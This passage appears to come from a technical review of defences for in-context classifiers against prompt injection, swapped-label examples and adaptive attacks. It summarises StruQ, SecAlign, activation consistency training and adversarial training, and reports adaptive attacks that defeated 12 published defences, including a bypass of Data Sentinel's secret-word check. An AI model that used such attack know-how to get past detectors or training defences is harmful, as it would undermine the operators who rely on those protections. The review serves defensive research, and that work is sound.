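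In some categories the measure exceeded 100 per cent, which means the trained model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the model is too defensive and recommend adding samples without conflicts. They didn't test attacks optimised against the trained models.

### Would a false example get through?

If training teaches a model to ignore only the instructions in its data, and the model still uses the rest of that data as before, then an example with a swapped label should mislead it as easily as it would mislead an untrained model, provided the example contains no instruction.

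The training samples support the claim that the methods target instructions. In StruQ and SecAlign, the unwanted answer is always a response to a second instruction. None of the samples described here uses a false label as the attack.

It is less certain that the model will treat a false example as containing no instruction. A swapped label isn't worded as a command, but the model infers its task partly from labelled examples. Ren and colleagues found that poisoned examples and a written instruction could produce similar answers from a small model. A model trained to ignore tasks set by its data might therefore also give less weight to a task implied by examples in that data.

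There is good evidence that developers want the model to keep using its data. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version of SecAlign, the preferred answer is the original model's own response to the uncontaminated instruction and data, so training rewards the model for using the data as it did before. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds harmless retrieved text to 70 per cent of the preference samples in which retrieved text isn't the source of the conflict. Otherwise, the model might learn to treat any retrieved text as a sign of an attack. Chen and colleagues compare the higher-ranked instruction to a function and the lower-ranked text to its input, but a function that works perfectly can still return a wrong answer if its input is false.

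The position of the examples in the prompt also matters. Many operators put them next to the instruction, in the part of the prompt that training teaches the model to trust. A false example there might keep all its influence. Moving the examples to the data part might reduce the influence of the false ones, but also that of the correct ones.

No experiment described here settles the question, because all the tests of these methods measure whether a model follows an injected instruction. The closest evidence comes from Pandey and Bhujang's tests of GPT-4o mini, which *SecAlign* uses as an example of a model said to have the instruction hierarchy. The model resisted direct orders but often accepted forged claims of authority, so a change of wording can defeat the training. However, those claims also contained a request, so the tests are weak evidence about text without one.

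A researcher could directly test whether SecAlign training protects a model against swapped labels. The model would receive the same eight labelled reviews before and after training, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones, and the researcher would try the examples in both parts of the prompt. If swapped labels lowered accuracy equally before and after training, SecAlign would offer no protection against them. If they did less harm after training but correct labels also helped less, the model would merely have become worse at learning from examples.

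### Training on altered examples

Anwar and colleagues also trained their linear-regression transformers to withstand altered examples. For each training prompt, they computed harmful examples in five gradient steps, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its prediction back to the true value. Because they computed new examples each time, the attack changed as the model improved.

Some models received adversarial training from the start, for 500,000 steps. Others had 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 steps of adversarial training. The two groups ended up about equally robust, so a developer may not need to retrain a model from scratch.

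Training against one type of change gave partial protection against others:

| Altered in training | Robustness to altered features | To altered labels | To both altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | large gain | modest gain | large gain |
| Labels | modest gain | large gain | modest gain |

The gain in the last column is large because each example has 20 feature values and one label, so an attack on both mostly changes features. Models trained with three altered examples per prompt could also resist attacks on seven, particularly if the training had altered features. Training on altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training on altered features barely affected it.

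This is the best evidence that a model can learn to discount false examples, but the task makes them unusually easy to identify because the true rule is exactly linear and the labels contain no noise. With seven of 40 examples altered, the other 33 fit one rule perfectly, and 20 are normally enough to determine it. Film reviews follow no such exact rule, and an honest reviewer's odd judgement can look just like a false label. Anwar and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a simple task.

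Deeper models were not consistently more robust in these tests. However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that deeper transformers resist such attacks better. It also describes a result closer to GGI, in which training with short adversarial suffixes in the context improved robustness to longer ones.

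### Does robustness grow with model size?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim that larger models are provably more robust. They derive a limit on a model's worst-case error:

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

N is the number of examples, d is the number of features, and m is the size of each attention head, which stands for the model's capacity. The last term shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The attack strength, ρ, is how far an adversary can shift the distribution of tasks. If the original and shifted distributions have the same spread, this shift is the distance between their averages.

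In this setting, the attacker makes unusual tasks more common but does not falsify any examples, so each prompt still contains genuine examples of the task the model has to perform. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a swapped label, a trigger or a suffix.

The bound also assumes a single layer of linear attention, regression tasks drawn from a normal distribution, and training that reaches the best possible weights. A deployed language model has many layers, nonlinear attention and a vocabulary of words, so it falls outside the bound.

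Zhang and colleagues draw two rules from the bound that don't follow from it. The first is that the largest tolerable shift grows with √m. Suppose C₁√d = 1, C₂ = ½, N = 100 and the operator will accept an increase of 1 in the error, ignoring the last term. The tolerable shift is then 3.58 for m = 100 and 4.00 for m = 400, but under the rule it would double. However large m becomes, the shift can't exceed 4.47, because the term with ρ²/√N remains. The second rule is that the number of extra examples needed grows with ρ². But if ρ doubles, N must grow sixteenfold to keep the ρ²/√N term constant, so N grows with ρ⁴. Adding examples also doesn't reduce the term that contains m.

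Zhang and colleagues report that a proof assistant verified their key derivations, and their synthetic tests came close to the √m rule, with a measured exponent of 0.453 instead of 0.5. They also say that tests on 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters were qualitatively consistent with the theory. But in Wei and colleagues' label-flipping experiments, the larger models followed false labels the most.

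### A guarantee for altered queries

The theorem in Kumano's paper concerns an attacker who can move the query a limited distance but leaves the examples unchanged. Each task has two classes whose features form mirror-image clouds around zero. The clouds have the same shape in every task but point in a random direction, which the model must infer from the examples.

A hypothetical example with two features shows what the model has to learn. In the positive class, feature A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and feature B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The best ordinary classifier gives B four times the weight of A, because B varies so little. But an attacker who can move the query by 0.57 can more than cancel B's mean of 0.5. The best classifier under attack gives the two features equal weight.

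| Weights on A and B | Accuracy, unmodified queries | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 89% | 80% |

Kumano proves that one linear transformer with fixed weights can approach the best possible accuracy under attack on every task in this family, including new ones. The gap from that best accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Adversarial training across many tasks leads to such a model, but ordinary training doesn't, even with unlimited data. As in the invented case, robustness can reduce accuracy on unmodified queries. It also requires more examples.

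The model needs enough layers for the complexity of the data, at least two in the invented case. The attack must also be too small to cancel the average difference between the classes. The proof that gradual training reaches the right weights covers only two-layer models. The theorem has little bearing on prompt injection, because adding a command to a review isn't a small movement of a point in a cloud.

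Altered table rows are much closer to the theorem's setting. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning did little for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, but they fine-tuned finished models on one dataset at a time. Their finding doesn't contradict Kumano's result, which suggests building the attack into the original training on a wide range of tasks.

### Matching the internal state of a clean prompt

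Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't specify what the model should answer. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, use pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing hostile text. They train the model so that its internal state just before it answers is the same for both:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{shared final tokens}} \left\| h_{\text{trained}}(\text{hostile prompt}) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

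The h terms are the model's internal vectors. The shared final tokens are about six formatting tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's. Training on these few positions is much simpler than training on whole responses, as the comparison method BCT does, because reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users reword harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. They used 500 hostile samples for injection and about 100 pairs per model for jailbreaks. They trained separate versions for the two problems, so the results show that the method suits both, but they don't show whether training against one protects against the other.

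Fixed injections rarely succeeded against ACT on three of the models. On GPT-OSS-20B, attacks succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time against ACT and 4.4 per cent against BCT on a benchmark of five classification tasks. ACT did better than BCT on the same model when Shah and colleagues trained a small language model to write injections against each defended model. This attacker succeeded in 37.0 per cent of cases against ACT and 57.4 per cent against BCT, where a case counted as a success if any of eight attempts worked. Neither method reliably protected Gemma-4-E4B-it. Against jailbreaks, ACT reduced the trained attacker's success to nearly zero on three models.

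The trained, adaptive attacker tried only to make the models print a fixed phrase. The classification tasks were tested only against fixed attacks, so the results don't measure how often an adaptive attacker could change a label.

Unlike StruQ, ACT doesn't depend on the hostile text being an instruction. A developer could pair a correctly labelled context with the same context containing one false label, and train the model to reach the same internal state for both. Shah and colleagues didn't try this. One risk is that a model that learns to disregard surprising labels would also disregard correct labels in an unusual task.

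### Attackers who know the defence

Developers often test a defence on attacks that others designed before it existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used gradients, reinforcement learning (which rewards a language model for writing successful attacks), evolutionary search, and a competition with over 500 human participants, but they didn't run every kind of attack on every defence. The table gives the main results of the automated attacks.

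| Approach | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Training | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | every case tested, 96%, 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case tested, 95% |

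Meta-SecAlign had let through only 2 per cent of fixed attacks on the same benchmark. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and models. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, access to the confidence scores. A reviewer who submits one text and never sees its label can't search in this way without a copy of the system to practise on. But human participants with limited information collectively succeeded on every case in a selected subset, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search.

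The Data Sentinel test is the closest to the film classifier. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attackers got past this check and made a sentiment classifier detect spam, or a spam detector classify sentiment, with over 80 per cent accuracy on the substituted task.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised during training. ACT doesn't optimise attacks during training, as Anwar and colleagues' method does, but it remained partly effective against a trained attacker model. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do better.

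None of the 12 defences was designed to resist poisoned examples. The next table shows which defences relevant to in-context classifiers have been tested against an attack optimised to defeat them.

| Defence | What the attacker alters | Optimised against the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples (Zhou and colleagues) | examples | no |
| ICLShield (Ren and colleagues) | examples and query | none reported |
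| Duplicate check (Alparslan) | table rows in the context | no |
| Adversarial training (Anwar and colleagues) | examples | yes, but only for linear regression |
| Adversarial in-context learning (Djilani and colleagues) | query row | yes, with gradients and evolutionary search |
| ACT (Shah and colleagues) | text in the data | yes, but not on classification tasks |
| Context-aware detection (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik) | retrieved text | yes, but on agents |

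Voting over fixed groups needs no such test for the changes its certificate covers.

An adaptive attacker targeting ICLShield would know how the operator selects clean examples and would choose the trigger, its position and the number of poisoned examples accordingly. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand. Manual testing takes unusually little effort for an in-context classifier, since each new attempt requires only an edit to the prompt.
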